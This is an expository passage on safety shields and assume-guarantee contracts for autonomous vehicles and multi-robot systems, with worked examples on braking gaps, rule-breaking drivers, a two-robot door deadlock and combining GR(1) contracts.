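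These numbers show that a shield can assume a hostile front car and still allow close following. We can't tell from them how much the hostile assumption restricts the rear car, because the comparison includes no shield that assumes a friendlier front car. Two assumptions in the game also help the rear car. Both cars have the same choices, so the front car can't brake harder than the rear car, as in the last row of the table of gaps. There is also no third car behind, so the rear car can always back away if the front car reverses towards it.

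In *SHARP*, Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021) address a different drawback of worst-case shields. Suppose an automated car wants to overtake a distracted driver. A planner that doesn't account for the shield pulls alongside, the other car drifts a little, and the shield brakes hard. The car stays safe but loses time, and its passengers have an unpleasant ride. The SHARP planner predicts when the shield is likely to step in and avoids those situations if it can.

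The shield assumes the driver may do anything within the limits of the model. The planner instead uses a probabilistic model in which a driver is more likely to choose an action the better it serves the driver's goal. It uses the driver's movements to estimate which lane the driver is heading for and how closely the driver follows this probabilistic model. If the driver does something unexpected, the planner becomes less confident in its predictions. A wrong prediction can lead to a worse plan but can't weaken the shield's guarantee.

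Hu and colleagues tested two versions of the SHARP planner on 50 recorded human trajectories for highway overtaking and 50 for crossing an intersection. The baseline planner used the same shield and predictions and was penalized for getting too close to the other car, but it did not anticipate the shield. SHARP improved performance by at least 16% on average, measured by the cost function summed over the drive.

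Recorded drivers can't react to the automated car. A third test used 50 simulated drivers who did react, and SHARP still did better than the other planner, although it doesn't model such reactions. Hu and colleagues list the lack of a reaction model as a limitation, along with the assumption that the car can observe everything accurately and the difficulty of planning for many people at once.

### People who break the rules

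Drivers run red lights, and pedestrians step into the road without looking. Pek and Althoff object that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) cannot give strong guarantees because it assumes people follow common-sense rules. Their own guarantee also holds only when other people behave as the traffic rules allow.

A car's program may assume that other road users obey traffic rules. If a collision happens, the record can prove that another road user broke the rules, which would help in court but doesn't protect the passengers. More usefully, the program can stop assuming that a particular road user obeys a rule once that person has broken it. The set of places this person might reach then grows, so the car has to keep further away.

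This only works if the violation becomes visible early enough. Suppose a driver approaches a red light at 15 metres per second and the shield assumes that the driver will stop, braking at up to 8 m/s² if necessary. The driver can still stop from 14 metres before the line, so the shield detects the violation less than a second before the car crosses it. If our car is travelling at the same speed, responds in 0.2 seconds and also brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 17 metres to stop. If it is closer than that to the crossing point when the shield detects the violation, it can't stop in time.

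The shield would have almost two seconds of warning if it assumed that drivers brake at 4 m/s² or less. But it would also raise a false alarm whenever somebody braked late. A designer has to choose between a shield that reacts to harmless drivers and one that detects dangerous drivers too late.

One of the five rules in RSS requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another, whoever is to blame. The IEEE standard also includes intersections where other road users ignore the right of way, so a model that follows it can't simply assume that people obey the rules there. These measures make accidents less likely when people break rules, but none of them restores the guarantee. The assumptions are still worth making, because a car that allowed for every possible violation could hardly drive at all.

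### Two robots and one door

Designers can't control how people behave, but they can often decide how other robots do. When they can, treating another shielded robot as an opponent can be needlessly restrictive.

Suppose a corridor has three cells in a row, with its only door in the middle cell. Robot A is in the left cell, robot B is in the right one, and both have to leave through the door. In each step, both robots simultaneously decide whether to wait or enter the middle cell. Sensors keep a robot from entering an occupied cell, but if both robots enter the empty middle cell together, they collide.

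A's worst-case shield makes A wait because B might enter, and B's shield makes B wait for the same reason. Neither robot ever leaves, because each shield guards against a move that the other shield already forbids.

It doesn't help if each shield simply assumes that the other robot will wait. Both shields would then let their robots enter, and the robots could collide. A priority rule solves the problem:

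| Robot | What its shield assumes | What its shield enforces |
|---|---|---|
| A | B stays out of the middle cell while A is in the corridor | nothing further |
| B | nothing | B stays out of the middle cell while A is in the corridor |

A can now enter at once, and B can enter after A leaves. The rule doesn't force A to leave, so B also has to rely on A wanting to.

RSS uses a similar asymmetry when it makes the rear car responsible for the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that would also require the front car to accelerate whenever somebody approached fast from behind. The front car might then have to accelerate because of the car behind and brake because of the car ahead. Under the RSS rule, a car can calculate an acceleration limit for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest one.

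Random choice can also break a deadlock, but it works better for reaching a goal than for staying safe. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to enter a green area alone while a second robot, moving at the same time, tries to prevent this. The second robot can counter any fixed choice, but if the first picks each of its two directions with positive probability, it reaches its goal with probability one. A failed attempt does no harm there. If our two robots tossed coins to decide whether to enter the middle cell, they would collide before either got out one time in three.

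### Splitting one shield among several agents

A central shield controlling both robots would allow three of the four combinations of moves and block only the one in which both enter. But the robots would have to communicate at every step, and the shield would grow quickly with the number of agents. Five robots with 100 possible positions each have ten billion possible combinations of positions.

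A designer can avoid the need for communication by giving each robot its own list of allowed moves, chosen so that every combination of moves from the two lists is safe. In the corridor, A's list or B's list may contain "enter", but not both. There is therefore no single most permissive solution, and the designer has to choose which robot may enter. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis studied this way of splitting a central shield in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

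Splitting can therefore make the shields more conservative, even though all the agents cooperate. Under the two lists, B cannot enter even when A waits, although the central shield would allow it. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* instead computes separate shields from the start and uses assume-guarantee reasoning to show that together they keep the whole system safe.

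### Relying on each other's promises

An assume-guarantee contract is an assume-guarantee specification for one component of a larger system. The priority rule consists of two such contracts, and B's promise doesn't depend on A's behaviour. The reasoning is less obviously sound if each agent relies on the other.

Suppose two automated shuttles circle the same ring road, so that each follows the other. Both keep the gap that RSS requires under the assumption that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 4 m/s². If that assumption holds, neither shuttle ever has to brake harder than 4 m/s². Each shuttle can therefore be guaranteed to stay within the limit as long as the other does, but this reasoning looks circular.

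We can divide time into steps and write H₁(t) for "shuttle 1 brakes no harder than 4 m/s² in step t", and H₂(t) for the same statement about shuttle 2. The contracts are:

- If H₂ held in every step before t, then H₁(t) holds.
- If H₁ held in every step before t, then H₂(t) holds.

There are no steps before step 0, so both conditions are satisfied there, and H₁(0) and H₂(0) hold. If both shuttles have kept their promises in every step before t, both conditions are satisfied at t, so H₁(t) and H₂(t) hold too. By induction, neither shuttle ever brakes harder than 4 m/s².

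The proof works because each promise depends only on earlier steps. Suppose each shuttle instead promised to brake gently whenever the other brakes gently in the *same* step. Both could then brake at 8 m/s² simultaneously without breaking their promises. The "one step longer" condition from *Conjoining Specifications* prevents this.

The proof also fails for liveness properties. If each robot in the corridor promises to leave eventually provided the other does, both can stay forever without breaking their promises. The induction doesn't apply because a robot that never leaves doesn't violate "eventually" at any particular step. At least one robot has to promise to leave without relying on the other.

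The shuttles still depend on the rest of the world, since one may have to brake harder than 4 m/s² if a pedestrian steps in front of it. When we combine the two contracts, we can drop the assumptions that the shuttles make about each other, because each shuttle's guarantee covers what the other assumes. The assumption about pedestrians remains and becomes part of the contract for the whole system.

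### Computing the combined contract

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) presents a program that automates this step for contracts in GR(1) form. The program combines the contracts of several components and removes the internal variables, leaving only what the system requires from its surroundings and what it guarantees in return.

They tested it on an emergency-braking system. A supervisor reads the distance to an obstacle and commands a speed, which the vehicle follows with an error of up to 0.5 metres per second. The road counts as "urgent" if the obstacle is at most 10 metres away, "warning" between 10 and 15 metres, and "clear" beyond that. When the road is clear, the supervisor may command any speed between a tenth and a fifth of the distance, so at 16 metres it may command between 1.6 and 3.2 metres per second. But the vehicle's contract assumes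 that any command to keep moving is for at least 2 metres per second.

The combined contract therefore requires the obstacle to be at least 20 metres away whenever the road is clear, a condition that appears in neither component's contract. The road always counts as clear when the obstacle is more than 15 metres away, so the system assumes that no obstacle is ever between 15 and 20 metres away. An obstacle that approaches slowly would break this assumption. The engineers could remove the condition by making the supervisor command at least 2 metres per second in this range, which its upper limit permits.

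The program can also work backwards from the vehicle and a safety target for the whole system to calculate what a missing supervisor would have to do. The existing supervisor met these requirements. Both calculations together took less than a second.

Larger systems may be harder to handle. In a test with yes-or-no variables, removing two took 0.06 seconds, removing six took 27 seconds, and removing eight took more than ten minutes. The exact result can also lie outside the GR(1) form, in which case the program returns a safe approximation. In random tests, its approximations never broke a guarantee, but only 35% of the non-trivial conditions it computed for the surroundings were as weak as possible. The conditions on a combined system's surroundings may therefore be stricter than necessary, as may the requirements for a missing component.
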